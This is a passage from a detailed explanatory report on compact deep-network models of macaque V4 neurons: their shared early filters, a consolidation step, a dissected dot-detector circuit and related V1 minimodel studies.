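Testing the compact models with a series of 11 target firing rates would show where their predictions begin to fail. Cowley's preferred images test only the top of the range, and the altered photographs test one step up and one step down. The experimenters would have to compare the target rates with the recorded ones, because a correlation would not reveal a constant overestimate. Running the same series with the large model and ResNet50 would show whether shrinking a model makes it better or worse at controlling neurons. Images on which a compact model and the large model make opposite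 predictions would be especially useful, because the neuron's response would show whether compression had removed something the neuron uses or corrected a mistake in the large model.

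## What the small models have in common

Cowley and colleagues report in the preprint that nearly all of the 219 compact models have the same shape, even though pruning could have left each one with a different number of filters in every layer. The filter counts below come from the preprint, and the other two columns follow from the network's design.

| Part | Typical number of filters | Size of the maps it produces | Patch of the picture behind each value |
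|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | about 50 | 112 × 112 | 5 × 5 pixels |
| Layer 2 | about 50 | 56 × 56 | 9 × 9 pixels |
| Layer 3 | about 50 | 28 × 28 | 17 × 17 pixels |
| Layer 4 | 5 to 10 | 28 × 28 | 33 × 33 pixels |
| Layer 5 | 5 to 10 | 28 × 28 | 49 × 49 pixels |
| Readout | 5 to 10 | one number | up to the whole picture |

Layers 1 and 2 must have the same number of filters, because each filter in layer 2 processes one map from layer 1. The rest of the pattern results from pruning.

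The sudden drop, called the consolidation step, takes place at the end of layer 3. There, weighted sums combine the results of about 50 filters into a handful of new maps, one for each filter in layer 4. With 8 new maps, this takes 50 × 8 = 400 weights, each of which determines how much one filter's result adds to or subtracts from one new map.

The researchers had considered two other outcomes but found no evidence for either. The first was that the compact models might have more filters in later layers, as object-recognition networks usually do, because a larger set of features makes it easier for a final weighted sum to separate categories. The second was that the models' sizes might vary greatly, with small networks for neurons that respond to edges and large ones for neurons with more complicated preferences. Because the number of filters drops at the same layer in almost every model,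 the researchers suggest that consolidation is a hallmark of processing in V4.

Differences in output partly explain the contrast with object recognition. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has to preserve many distinctions until the end, while a compact model produces one number and must discard most of its information somewhere. The readout could do this, since it can combine up to 100 maps in one weighted sum, but the models narrow two layers earlier.

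The order of pruning did not cause the narrowing. The team had pruned from the last layer backwards, which cut the late layers first. When they pruned from the first layer to the last instead, the median rose from 164 filters to 264, but the early layers still kept far more filters than the late ones.

However, both versions used the same 90% variance rule. If 100 unrelated filters vary equally, the rule keeps 90, but if 8 filters account for 90% of the variance, it keeps only 8. The counts therefore reflect how evenly activity is spread within a layer. The accuracy of the retrained models confirms that a few filters are enough in the late layers, but it does not show that each early layer needs all 50 of its filters.

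### Similar filters, different outputs

Two models can have the same number of early filters but different filters. The researchers suspected that the models' early layers share a set of simple features, which each model then combines in its own way. They tested this by comparing the models' filters and then their activity.

To compare filters, the team drew two separate sets of 100 at random from the same layer across the models. They scaled each filter so that its squared weights added up to 1. For each pair of filters, they multiplied the weights position by position, summed the products and took the absolute value of the sum as the similarity score. They then matched the most similar pair, removed it, repeated this with the remaining filters, and averaged the scores of the matched pairs.

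For example, a two-by-two filter for a vertical edge has weights of −0.5 on the left and +0.5 on the right after scaling. It scores 1 against an identical filter. Against the reverse filter, with the positive weights on the left, the products of the matching weights add up to −1, which also counts as 1. Against a horizontal-edge filter, the products cancel and the score is 0.

Over 500 repetitions, the filters in layers 2 and 3 matched significantly better than those in layers 4 and 5. The team had smoothed all four layers the same way, so smoothing alone cannot explain the difference. They did not rank layer 1, whose filters they had left unsmoothed, or the readout, whose grids are much larger.

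Similar filters can still produce different results if they receive different inputs or if the next step combines them differently. The team therefore also compared the models' activity, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one layer's responses to n pictures, with a row for each feature and a column for each picture, after subtracting each row's mean. Let Y be the same table for another model. Then

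K(X, Y) = trace(XᵀX YᵀY) ÷ (n − 1)²

CKA(X, Y) = K(X, Y) ÷ √(K(X, X) × K(Y, Y))

The matrix XᵀX has one entry for each pair of pictures, which is large and positive when the layer responds to both in a similar way. The trace multiplies the matching entries for the two models and adds up the results. A CKA of 1 means that the two layers' responses are identical apart from their overall scale and a rotation of the features, such as a change in their order. A CKA of 0 means that no feature in one layer is correlated with any feature in the other. Here are three invented comparisons, each with three pictures:

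| Responses in model A | Responses in model B | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | −5, 0, 5 | 1 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, −2, 1 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 | two features: −1, 0, 1 and 1, −2, 1 | 0.32 |

In the last row, model B contains model A's only feature and another that varies more. The score is low because CKA depends strongly on the features that vary most.

The team used CKA to compare every pair of models on 10,000 ordinary photographs. The models were significantly more alike in layers 1 and 2 than in layers 3 and 4. For the final outputs, where CKA is the squared correlation, the average was only 0.11, meaning that one model's responses account for about 11% of the variation in another's.

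The models' features must differ, because the models were even less alike in layer 5 than in their outputs. The maps in that layer still cover the whole picture, and the readout has not yet weighted any location, so the differences there can't arise just because two neurons respond to different parts of the picture.

Layer 3's filters match well across models, as in layer 2, but its activity differs more, as in layer 4. One would expect this if the models share filters up to that point and then combine the filters' outputs differently. The *Nature* abstract by Cowley and colleagues describes the same pattern, with similar early filters followed by consolidation "in distinct ways".

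### One set of early filters for every neuron

If the early filters are similar enough, one set should work for all 219 neurons. To test this, the team built a shared model with the same number of filters in each of its first three layers, and varied that number. Layers 4 and 5 always had 100 filters each. They trained it to copy the large model's predictions for all 219 neurons, without pruning it.

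Ten filters in each early layer, or 30 in total, were enough to predict the neurons' responses better than ResNet50 did. Accuracy began to level off at around 50 filters per layer. For five example neurons, the preferred images synthesised with 50 shared filters per layer resembled those from models with 100 or 200.

The shared model uses few weights per neuron. Its five layers, with 50 filters in each early layer, have 30,000 weights, excluding batch normalisation. Each neuron's factorised readout adds 28 × 28 + 100 = 884 weights. The total for all 219 neurons is about 224,000 weights, or roughly 1,000 per neuron, compared with 12,000 for a typical compact model.

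The authors conclude that V4 neurons can have very different preferences without each needing its own dedicated circuit in V1 and V2. The shared model supports this, but it does not reproduce the consolidation step, because it widens from 50 filters in layer 3 to 100 in layer 4, where the compact models narrow. According to the preprint's methods, all the neurons also share layers 4 and 5, so they differ only in their readouts. A sudden narrowing after layer 3 is therefore not the only way to specialise.

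The shapes of the early filters matter. When the team fixed the filters in the first three layers at their random starting values and trained everything else, including the weights that combine the filters' results, the models predicted the neurons less accurately. The later weights did not fully make up for the random filters. The gap narrowed as the number of filters grew, which the team had expected because a large enough random set preserves all the information in the picture. The test does not show that the trained filters are specific to V4, since filters from a network trained for another visual task might have worked just as well.

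### What else could make the models alike

Some of the resemblance may come from how the team built and compared the models. The possibilities that follow are this report's analysis, and the preprint does not test them.

A patch of five by five pixels can contain little more than an edge, a spot or a change of colour, so early layers may look alike even in networks with different purposes. Comparing the compact models with networks trained on unrelated tasks would show how much of the similarity is specific to V4.

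CKA can also overstate similarity when a layer has many more values than there are pictures. Even unrelated random features then receive a high score, because each layer's responses to any two different pictures are almost uncorrelated. If the team used every position in the maps, a typical layer 2 would have 56 × 56 × 50 = 156,800 values for each of the 10,000 photographs. Layer 3, with 8 outgoing maps, would have 6,272, so the number of values would fall below the number of pictures at the same layer where the measured similarity drops. Neighbouring positions in a photograph are strongly correlated, which reduces the overstatement, but the formula in the preprint does not correct for what remains.

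The fixed design may help explain why the models narrow at the same place. All of them shrink their maps in layers 2 and 3, and they narrow at the end of layer 3, as soon as the shrinking is complete. If the team moved the shrinking to layers 3 and 4, or added a layer, the narrowing might move too.

The compact models were also all trained to copy the same large model, which already combines shared features with a separate readout for each neuron. That structure did not have to reappear in the compact models, because each learned only from the predicted responses of one neuron and had no access to the large model's internal features. But because they all copy the same model on the same 12 million photographs, they are not independent evidence about the brain.

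*Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* (Willeke et al.) used ResNet50 features to predict V4 responses, and found groups of V4 neurons whose preferred images resembled those of units in artificial networks. Its peer reviewers raised a similar concern. One asked whether ResNet was "just re-stating what it already knows", and two called for tests with other kinds of network.

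A useful test would be to distil and prune networks that copy random weighted sums of the large model's features, which would not correspond to any neuron. If these networks had the same early filters as the compact models and narrowed at the same layer, the pattern would reflect the method more than V4.

Another test would be to train small networks without a teacher. Cowley's team could not do this with about 2,000 pictures per session, but a larger set may be enough. For *A large calcium-imaging dataset reveals a systematic V4 organization for natural scenes* (2023), Wang, Yao and colleagues recorded V4 responses to at least 17,000 photographs in each of three monkeys. A small network trained directly on those recordings reached 68.8% of the achievable correlation, compared with 73.1% for one that first copied a larger network. But each point in the recordings combined the activity of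 many cells, and single neurons may be harder to fit.

### Layers, brain areas and connections

The layers of a compact model do not correspond to V1, V2 and V4. The team chose five layers, and another number might have predicted the neurons equally well. Each brain area contains many interconnected cells and receives signals from later areas, while a layer performs one round of filtering. The team compares the early filters to V1 neurons that respond to edges and V2 neurons that prefer textures, but does not assign any layer to an area.

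A filter differs from a neuron because a network applies each filter at every position, while the brain needs separate cells for different parts of the scene. Fifty filters in layer 1 produce 50 × 112 × 112 = 627,200 values. The result is therefore about how many kinds of early feature a V4 neuron might need, not how many cells supply them. Even that number is provisional, because the models leave a large share of the neurons' responses unexplained, and some of that share may depend on features the models lack.

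The authors predict that, in the brain, the same V1 or V2 neuron contributes, directly or through other cells, to several V4 neurons with different preferences. They also predict that each V4 neuron has precise connections that balance the features it receives. They propose testing these predictions by tracing nerve fibres and perturbing circuits.

For example, researchers could inject tracers of two colours at V4 sites with different preferences and look for V2 cells that contain both. Such cells would support the first prediction, but shared inputs would not be very surprising where many neurons analyse the same part of a scene. Precise connections are harder to demonstrate, because a tracer does not show how strongly one cell affects another. Researchers could instead switch a small group of V2 cells on or off while recording several V4 neurons. If the models are right, this should raise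 the responses of some V4 neurons and lower those of others, depending on their preferences.

### Neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses

Recent recordings also suggest that V4 neurons weigh features against one another. In their study of dual-feature selectivity, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues used their models of V1 and V4 neurons to find the photographs that should produce the strongest and weakest responses. Many neurons had a baseline firing rate well above zero, so a picture could lower their activity as well as raise it. For these neurons, the photographs predicted to produce the weakest responses shared recognisable features, such as a particular texture or combination of colours.

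In V4, a photograph's similarity to a neuron's most and least effective pictures explained an average of 23% of the variation in the model's predicted responses, compared with 4% when the reference pictures were chosen at random. Features that excited one neuron often suppressed another, including when the two neurons came from different monkeys. This fits the idea that neurons share a common set of features but weight them differently. However, the evidence comes partly from models and does not show which circuits cause the suppression.

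*A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) tested such suppression directly. Cowley and Smith co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent confirmation of the compact models. The team searched 500,000 photographs for those that models predicted would excite or suppress V4 neurons most, then showed the selected photographs to a monkey. A typical neuron responded less to the suppressive pictures than to about 94% of random photographs, and less than to the blank grey screen that followed.

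Gondur and colleagues suggest that a V4 neuron could combine excitatory and inhibitory inputs from cells that each signal a single kind of feature, so that one feature excites it and another suppresses it. A consolidation step with positive and negative weights does much the same, so a preferred image shows only part of what that step computes. Gondur and colleagues also found that a neuron's preferred feature gave little information about the feature that suppressed it. Two compact models with similar preferred images could therefore have quite different consolidation steps.

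### Neighbours with similar preferences

The compact models' outputs correlate weakly with one another, which fits the variety of features known to matter in V4. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists colour, curvature, corners, texture, three-dimensional solids and local form. Cowley's team sorted the preferred images by eye into groups such as edges, curves and dots, but did not claim that the neurons themselves form groups.

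Other laboratories have found such groups in the layout of V4. Wang and colleagues used a fluorescent indicator of neural activity to map the surface of V4, then trained a model to predict which photographs each point preferred. The map contained distinct patches for colours, textures, edges, curves and parts of faces. They then showed two of the monkeys the photographs chosen for each patch. In one animal 78% of the classified points responded most to the set for their own patch, and in the other 87% did. Recordings of single cells roughly agreed with the map.

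Willeke et al. looked at how neurons' preferences vary with depth in the cortex, using 32-contact probes spanning about two millimetres. Neurons along the same probe tended to have more similar preferred images than neurons recorded elsewhere, according to both human observers and a computer measure of image similarity. One reviewer cautioned that contacts on the same probe might pick up related signals for technical reasons, and asked for a check of the raw responses before any model fitting.

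Neighbouring neurons could be similar even though the average squared correlation is 0.11, because that average covers all pairs of models, including pairs from different monkeys. The smallest patches that Wang and colleagues counted cover about a third of a square millimetre, enough for roughly two of Cowley's electrodes, so most pairs of compact models must describe neurons from different patches. The preprint does not report whether models of neurons recorded at closer electrodes have more similar consolidation steps.

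## How one small model detects dots

If a V4 neuron's preferences come from its consolidation step, examining that step closely should show how a preference arises. Cowley and colleagues try this in the preprint with a single compact model. They looked through the preferred images of all their models and chose the one that most resembled a dot detector. The photographs and synthesised images it responded to most strongly typically contained two to five dots. Because they selected it this way, it is an unusually clear case, and other models may be harder to interpret.

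Photographs differ in many ways at once, so the team also tested the model on drawn dots, varying one property at a time:

| Property | Pictures | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| Place | one dot with a radius of 5 pixels, at 784 positions | right of the centre |
| Size | one dot at the best position, radius 2 to 22 pixels | radius of about 5 pixels |
| Number | 1 to 10 dots within 25 pixels of the best position, in ten random arrangements each | three dots, or three to four |

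On the monkeys' screen, a dot with a 5-pixel radius would have been 7 to 10 millimetres wide, seen from 57 centimetres away.

### Removing filters to find the ones that matter

The team searched the model's first three layers for dot-shaped filters, the obvious way to detect a dot, and found none. An example of such a filter is a white spot ringed with black, which describes one type of retinal cell. The team then used ablation, setting a filter's weights to zero to see what the model loses.

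To measure the loss, they defined a dot size invariance index (DSI) for each filter:

DSI = Σₓ (aₓ − bₓ)² ÷ Σₓ bₓ²

Here x is the dot size, b is the intact model's response and a is its response without the filter. For both a and b, the team subtracted the average over all sizes, because removing some filters raised or lowered every response by the same amount without changing the model's size preference.

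Some invented responses show how the index behaves:

| Model | Responses to a tiny, small and large dot | Measured from their average | DSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20, 80, 20 | −20, 40, −20 | |
| Without filter A | 30, 90, 30 | −20, 40, −20 | 0 |
| Without filter B | 10, 40, 10 | −10, 20, −10 | 0.25 |
| Without filter C | 25, 25, 25 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Without filter D | 40, 160, 40 | −40, 80, −40 | 1 |

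Removing filter C gives a score of 1 and makes the model indifferent to size, as the index's name suggests. Removing filter D also gives a score of 1, but it doubles the preference. The index measures how much the preference changes, so one has to look at the model's responses to know what kind of change it was. The index also makes partial losses look small, because it squares them. Removing filter B, which supplies half of the preference, scores only 0.25. If an ablation only shrinks the preference, a score of 0.5 means about 70% of it is gone.

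In the real model, one filter in layer 4 scored 0.94. Without it, the model responded almost equally to every dot size. Almost all the filters in layers 1 to 3 scored below 0.5, and the team concludes that no single layer-3 filter contributed strongly. This slightly understates their role, since one scored about two-thirds, but none was as important as the layer-4 filter.

The difference comes from the model's structure. The consolidation step adds up the results of the 54 layer-3 filters to make one map, and the layer-4 filter works on that map. Removing the layer-4 filter therefore discards the whole sum, rather than the single term lost by removing a layer-3 filter.

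To find out which terms mattered, the team removed layer-3 filters cumulatively. They first removed the filter whose loss raised the index least, then tested the remaining filters again and removed the next least important, and so on. They could remove about 40 of the 54 before the preference for size changed much. The team then studied the last 12.

This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never reverses a choice. If two filters do the same job, it can remove either one with little effect, after which the other will look essential. The 12 remaining filters are therefore enough to preserve the preference for size, but a different set might have been enough too.

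### Four curves and two edges

Cowley and colleagues could explain six of the 12 filters. Four receive layer 2 maps that are active along the dot's corner curves, one at the upper left, one at the upper right and two below. These filters have positive weights, so they excite the next stage. The other two respond to large edges and have negative weights, so they inhibit it. The consolidation step adds the outputs at each position, and the totals then pass through a ReLU.

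The model detects a dot when the signals from all four curves fall in the same place, which depends on how far apart the curves are. A rough calculation from the network's dimensions shows why a radius of 5 pixels works well. A layer-3 filter is five positions wide, and neighbouring positions in the map it reads are two pixels apart, so it can move a signal at most 4 pixels up, down or to either side. The middle of each corner curve is radius ÷ √2 from the dot's centre, both horizontally and vertically. That distance is 3.5 pixels for a radius of 5, so all four signals can reach the centre, but 10.6 pixels for a radius of 15, which is too far for any of them. The calculation treats each signal as a point, although the first two layers spread it out somewhat.

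The next table follows three dots through the circuit. Its numbers are invented, including the threshold of 5 that the total must exceed. In the real network, batch normalisation can act as a threshold by shifting the total before the ReLU.

| | Tiny dot | Small dot | Large dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from each corner curve | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Signals that fall in the same place | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total excitation there | 4 | 12 | 6 |
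| Inhibition from the two edge filters | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Excitation minus inhibition | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| After subtracting 5 and applying the ReLU | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The tiny dot fails because its curves are too short to produce much activity, even though their signals overlap. The large dot produces strong signals, but in four separate places, and its long edges inhibit the total. Without that inhibition, each place would have 6 − 5 = 1 left over. Later layers combine activity from different places, so the large dot would contribute a total of 4, more than half of the 7 that the small dot would produce without inhibition. In the real model, the cut-off is less sharp, and a large dot still leaves a little activity.

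The team explains six of the 12 filters in layer 3 and describes the other six as redundant or weaker in their effects. The preprint does not report what happens when these other six are removed, which would be the most direct check that the explained six are enough.

The filters that the team removed earlier still have uses. The test pictures contained only a single dot, so a filter that suppresses leaves or brickwork would have had nothing to suppress. Cowley and colleagues suggest that these filters deal with background textures, inhibit the response to features other than dots, or help select for the number of dots. The circuit explains why the model prefers one size of drawn dot to another, but it does not fully explain the model's responses to photographs, which the team had used to score its accuracy.

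### From one dot to several

The team repeated the single-filter ablations with an index for the number of dots and found that removing any one filter did little to change the model's preference for about three dots. They conclude that this preference instead emerges in the readout, where the model combines its last maps.

The maps that reach layer 5 mark the places where the model has detected a dot. Some layer-5 filters spread this activity into a wide excitatory region around the dots, and others produce a slightly narrower inhibitory region. Subtracting the inhibitory region from the excitatory one leaves an outline around the whole group. The readout then increases the response if the outline has the right size and position.

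The same steps are easier to follow on a line. Suppose excitation extends 2 units beyond the outermost dots and inhibition extends 1 unit, leaving an outline 2 units beyond the dots. Suppose also that the readout has negative weights up to 2 units from the centre, positive weights from 3 to 5 units, and none further out. A single dot at the centre has its outline at 2 units, which lowers the response. A group reaching 2 units to either side has its outline at 4 units, which raises the response. If the group reaches 5 units, the outline is at 7 units and has no effect.

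A circuit like this measures how far the dots extend rather than how many there are, so two dots far apart could have much the same effect as three. The drawn pictures cannot distinguish the effect of extent from that of number, because the team placed the dots at random and more dots usually cover a larger area. Showing the same number of dots at different spacings would separate the two effects.

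The preprint's main text instead attributes the preference largely to the layer-4 filter. That filter's strongest weights lie around its rim, which favours dots some distance apart. Both mechanisms may contribute. But if the layer-4 filter were the main cause, removing it should have greatly changed the preference for number, and the team found no filter whose removal did so.

### Dot-selective neurons in V4

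Only recordings can confirm a model's suggestion that V4 contains dot-selective neurons. The team picked five compact models that resembled dot detectors and, in a later session, showed a monkey the models' preferred images together with drawn dots. They matched models to neurons in the same way as in the wider tests. The preprint lists only one session with enough artificial pictures for this test, and that session yielded 54 neurons.

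| Neuron | Preferred dot size | Preferred number of dots | Preferred images that beat random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tiniest | three or more | photographs and synthesised images |
| 2 | tiniest | one | photographs and synthesised images |
| 3 | small | two | photographs and synthesised images |
| 4 | small | one | photographs and synthesised images |
| 5 | tiniest | three or more | photographs only |

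All five neurons also responded more to dots in some places than in others. Nine of the ten sets of preferred images produced a significantly higher median response than random photographs did. The exception was the set synthesised for neuron 5. A one-sided test for a higher response gave a p-value of 0.922, which means that the response was, if anything, lower. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the original neuron may have drifted out of the electrodes' reach or that the model was wrong. Neuron 5 did respond strongly to the photographs chosen by the same model, so the model must have matched the neuron to some extent. The compact models had also overestimated responses to synthesised images in those wider tests.

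Drawn dots provide stronger evidence than preferred images alone because they contain no texture, colour or background that might have driven the neuron instead. However, most neurons will respond more to one dot size than another, even if they respond more strongly still to something other than dots. The preprint does not report how the other neurons recorded that day responded to drawn dots, so readers cannot tell how unusual these five were. The five were also chosen because they resembled dot detectors, so they do not show how common such cells are.

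Independent support comes from the V4 maps that Wang and colleagues made by imaging other monkeys. One patch on their map preferred photographs with dots. They then imaged single cells where this patch meets one that prefers faces, and found that some responded most to dots and others to faces. The individual cells varied more in their preferences than the map suggested, as do the five neurons in the table.

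Together, the two studies are good evidence that some macaque V4 neurons are selective for dots. Cowley told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that human brains "most likely" have them too. The similarity of the two visual systems makes this a reasonable guess, but neither study included recordings from people.

### Does the brain use this circuit?

The evidence that V4 detects dots with four curves and two edges is much weaker, because it comes from dissecting a model. The session with the five neurons did not test this circuit. The dissected model matched a neuron in a different monkey, so it was not among the five models used in that session.

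Other circuits could produce the same preference for small dots. A filter with a positive centre and a negative surround also responds weakly to a tiny dot, which covers only part of its centre, and to a large one, which spills into the surround. The retina already contains cells of this kind, and a V4 neuron could combine their signals. The compact model does not use such a filter, but it learned by copying a larger model's outputs, which did not require it to copy the brain's wiring.

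The same circuit may not explain all dot detectors. Three of the five recorded neurons preferred the tiniest dots, to which the dissected model responds only weakly. The circuits for those three neurons would need at least a different balance of weights.

The parts that the circuit needs seem to exist. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports patches of V4 in two macaques that respond selectively to curves or to corners. This shows that V4 represents features of roughly the right kind, but not that dot-selective neurons receive signals from these patches. The circuit also needs inhibition that targets specific neurons, whereas researchers have usually thought of inhibition in the visual cortex as broad, damping many neurons regardless of which features they respond to. Karantzas and colleagues point to wiring studies in mice and flies in which particular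 types of inhibitory cell connect to particular groups of excitatory cells. These studies make specific inhibition more plausible but don't show that it occurs in macaque V4.

Cowley and colleagues call the mechanism a "testable circuit hypothesis" in their *Nature* abstract. In Pecchia's article, Smith similarly describes the small models as a way to develop hypotheses for the laboratory.

Some tests of the circuit would need only new pictures. If an experimenter drew the four corner curves of a small dot and left out the middle, the circuit should still respond, but less as the curves move apart. A neuron with a simple centre and surround should respond much less to this hollow figure than to the filled dot. Adding a long edge beside a small dot should also reduce the circuit's response. These tests could rule the circuit out, but to confirm it, researchers would have to find the cells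 that supply its signals. For example, if they switched off the neurons that respond to large edges, a dot-selective neuron should begin to respond to larger dots.

### Dots and eyes

The most widely repeated idea about these neurons is that they help primates notice eyes. Cowley told NPR that the dot-selective neurons interested the team because "primates are very drawn to eyes". In its announcement, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes eyes as "dots loaded with information". Pecchia goes further and lists the eyes in a face among the features that the models show individual neurons detecting.

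The preprint says the neurons might help to detect eyes or groups of distant objects, such as a flock of geese. The news coverage left out the second possibility. None of the preprint's experiments compares the two. The most relevant result is from the squirrel photograph, in which smoothing the eyes lowered one model's predicted response most. However, that was a prediction for a single picture, and the preprint does not identify the model as a dot detector.

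The neurons' preferences also leave it unclear whether they detect eyes or fruit. Eyes come in pairs, but only one of the five neurons preferred two dots. Two preferred one dot, as a neuron that detects a single eye might. A preference for three or more dots fits a cluster of berries at least as well as a face. The dissected model's preferred dot is about a centimetre wide at a distance of 57 centimetres, which is roughly the size of either an iris or a small fruit.

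Results from other laboratories are mixed on whether neurons that prefer dots are linked to eyes. In Wang and colleagues' map, the patch that prefers faces is next to, but separate from, the one that prefers dots, and according to their model it responds to features such as the nose and mouth. When they recorded the patch's responses to 12 photographs with parts covered up, hiding the small region the model had identified reduced the response more than hiding everything else. They also note that Willeke et al. found groups of V4 neurons whose preferred images included eyes. But an eye contains a dark disc on a pale background, so a neuron that responds to any dot would also respond to eyes.

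*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* compared recording sites along the route from V1 to IT by labelling the pictures that drove them best. Sites in IT responded strongly to pictures of monkeys, humans and other mammals. The pictures that drove V4 sites best came from a broad range of categories, including water and plants. This is evidence against a general bias towards faces or animals in V4, but the recordings may have missed a small group of neurons with such a bias.

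The link to eyes is so far only a suggestion about what the neurons might be useful for. Researchers could test whether the neurons respond to anything about an eye beyond its shape by recording them while a monkey looks at faces with the eyes open, closed or replaced by plain dots. To show that monkeys rely on these neurons to find eyes, researchers would have to silence them and test whether the monkeys became worse at noticing eyes but not at noticing other small round things.

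## Other visual areas, larger populations and moving images

The results described so far come from V4, the only area that Cowley's team covered in the 2023 preprint. The team extended the work to V1 and IT in the *Nature* paper. In the abstract, they report "strong model compression" in both areas and call it a general computational principle of the visual cortex. The abstract has no model sizes, scores or neuron counts for either area.

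A compression ratio depends on the size of the starting model as well as the final one, so it can't show on its own how simple the neurons are. Going from 60 million parameters to 12,000 is a 5,000-fold reduction, and so is going from 6 million to 1,200. IT neurons respond to more complex shapes than V1 neurons, so their models might need more filters. Checking this requires the final model sizes and the accuracy lost in each area.

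### Minimodels of V1

The closest independent evidence concerns V1. Du and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, started with a network that predicted V1 responses well and removed parts of it for as long as the accuracy held. They recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice with a microscope that detects a fluorescent signal of neural activity. Each mouse saw at least 32,000 natural images, with up to 65,000 presentations, which would take about two and a half hours at 7.5 images per second.

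The team showed 500 test images ten times each and kept the 14,504 neurons with reliable responses to them. Their score is the fraction of explainable variance explained:

score = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) ÷ (total variance − noise variance)

A perfect model's only errors come from noise, so it scores 1.

Two convolutional layers were nearly enough. The table compares the team's networks with an earlier design trained on the same recordings:

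| Convolutional layers | Du's networks | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

A linear-nonlinear model reached only 0.31. The earlier design predicts each neuron's response from a single position in the last maps, whereas Du's readout sums over a whole region. The team found that this wider readout accounts for most of their model's advantage, which suggests that the extra layers in older models partly made up for a narrow readout.

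For monkeys, the team reused Cadena and colleagues' 7,250 images and recordings from 166 V1 neurons. Cadena and colleagues had concluded that the best V1 models need at least four nonlinear steps. Du's two-layer network scored 0.56, the same as a four-layer one. Cadena's best model, which used five layers of an object-recognition network, scored 0.50. The number of layers a neuron seems to need therefore depends on what each layer can do. For example, Du's first-layer filters are 25 pixels wide, and a stack of three-by-three filters would need 12 layers to cover the same patch if the maps kept their full size.

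Earlier results had suggested that V1 neurons might need only small models. In 2017, *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* found that a relatively shallow network predicted macaque V1 best. In Cadena's model, each neuron relied mainly on a few of the 256 feature maps. On average, 20 maps accounted for 82% of the sum of a neuron's squared readout weights.

Du's team then reduced the number of filters. Sixteen were enough in the first layer, and they resembled the stripes and ringed spots of classical vision research. The second layer still needed about 320 to predict all the neurons together. The team suspected that each neuron used only a few of these, so they gave every neuron its own second layer and kept the 16 first-layer filters fixed. They called these single-neuron models minimodels.

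Each minimodel began with 64 second-layer filters. During training, the team penalised the readout weights w by

penalty = (Σ|w|)² ÷ Σw²

Four equal weights give a penalty of 4, whatever their size, and a single non-zero weight gives 1. The penalty is therefore a rough count of the filters in use, and it pushes the weights of unhelpful filters to zero. The minimodels used an average of 32 second-layer filters for mouse neurons and 7 for monkey neurons. They scored 0.71 and 0.56 respectively, the same as the larger networks that predicted all the neurons together.

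The monkey minimodels closely resemble the compact models of V4, with a common set of early filters followed by a few later ones for each neuron. But the mouse minimodels widen from 16 filters to 32, so not every accurate small model narrows abruptly. Du and colleagues say that the V1 population as a whole expands a small bank of filters into a large set of features. This is compatible with narrowing in single neurons, since each one can use a different small part of that set.

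### Where tolerance for change arises

Du's team used the minimodels to study texture invariance, a neuron's tendency to respond alike to different pieces of the same texture. They cut 350 pieces from each of 16 large photographs and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's responses came from differences between textures. Here is a simplified version with two textures, two pieces of each and invented responses:

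| | Gravel | Bark | Variance between textures | Total variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 8, 10 | 2, 4 | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Neuron B | 2, 10 | 0, 8 | 1 | 17 | 0.06 |

Neuron A distinguishes gravel from bark whichever piece it sees. Neuron B responds mostly to the particular piece.

In both mouse and monkey minimodels, this share rose mainly at the readout, where the model combines its second-layer features into one prediction, whereas invariance is usually thought to build up gradually over many stages. The share was higher in models that summed over a larger region and in those that combined less similar features. The dot detector in V4 is partly similar, because its preference for small dots also appeared only after the model combined many features.

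The design of the minimodels may have favoured this result. They have only two layers before the readout, which leaves few stages for a gradual increase, and only the readout sums signals over large regions. In mice, the team confirmed that the minimodels' invariance matched that of the recorded neurons, but the finding about where the invariance arises comes from the models. If the models are right, the signals reaching a V1 neuron should have little texture invariance. Researchers could test this with new fluorescent sensors that show many of a single neuron's inputs at once.

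### Direct fitting or distillation

Du's team fitted the minimodels directly to recordings, while Cowley's team had to distil theirs from a large model.

| | Mouse V1 minimodels | Monkey V1 minimodels | Monkey V4 compact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons modelled | 14,504 | 166 | 219 |
| Source of training responses | recordings | recordings | large model's predictions |
| Training images | about 27,500 to 47,900 per mouse | 5,800 | 12 million |
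| Score | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The V4 score is noise-corrected R², so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

Direct fitting prevents a small model from inheriting a large model's mistakes. It also rules out a shared teacher model as the cause of any resemblance between two neurons' second layers. But it requires enough pictures for each neuron. In Du's experiments, accuracy rose with the number of training images but hardly changed with the number of neurons fitted together. This surprised the team, because each added neuron should help train the shared filters. Fitting one neuron at a time was slightly less accurate, but the difference disappeared when the first-layer filters came from a network trained on all the neurons.

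Direct fitting failed for Cowley and colleagues, who had around 2,000 pictures per session. It worked for monkey V1 with 5,800 training images, which suggests that it doesn't always require tens of thousands. But V4 neurons may be harder to fit, and the two teams' networks had different designs. To separate the effect of the number of pictures from that of the brain area, researchers could show about 6,000 pictures to the same V4 neurons and then fit both kinds of small model.

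### Shallow networks and the mouse

Other work on mice also supports shallow networks, although its models were task-driven. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (Nayebi, Kong and colleagues, 2023) compared many networks with recordings of 1,731 units in six areas of the mouse visual cortex, made while mice viewed 118 natural scenes 50 times each. The best model used the first four layers of AlexNet and reached 90% of the accuracy with which one mouse's responses predict another's. VGG16, a deeper network that earlier mouse studies had borrowed from primate research, reached 56%.

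The two networks also differed in training and image size. The team's other results help to separate these effects:

| Network | Training | Image width in pixels | Neural predictivity |
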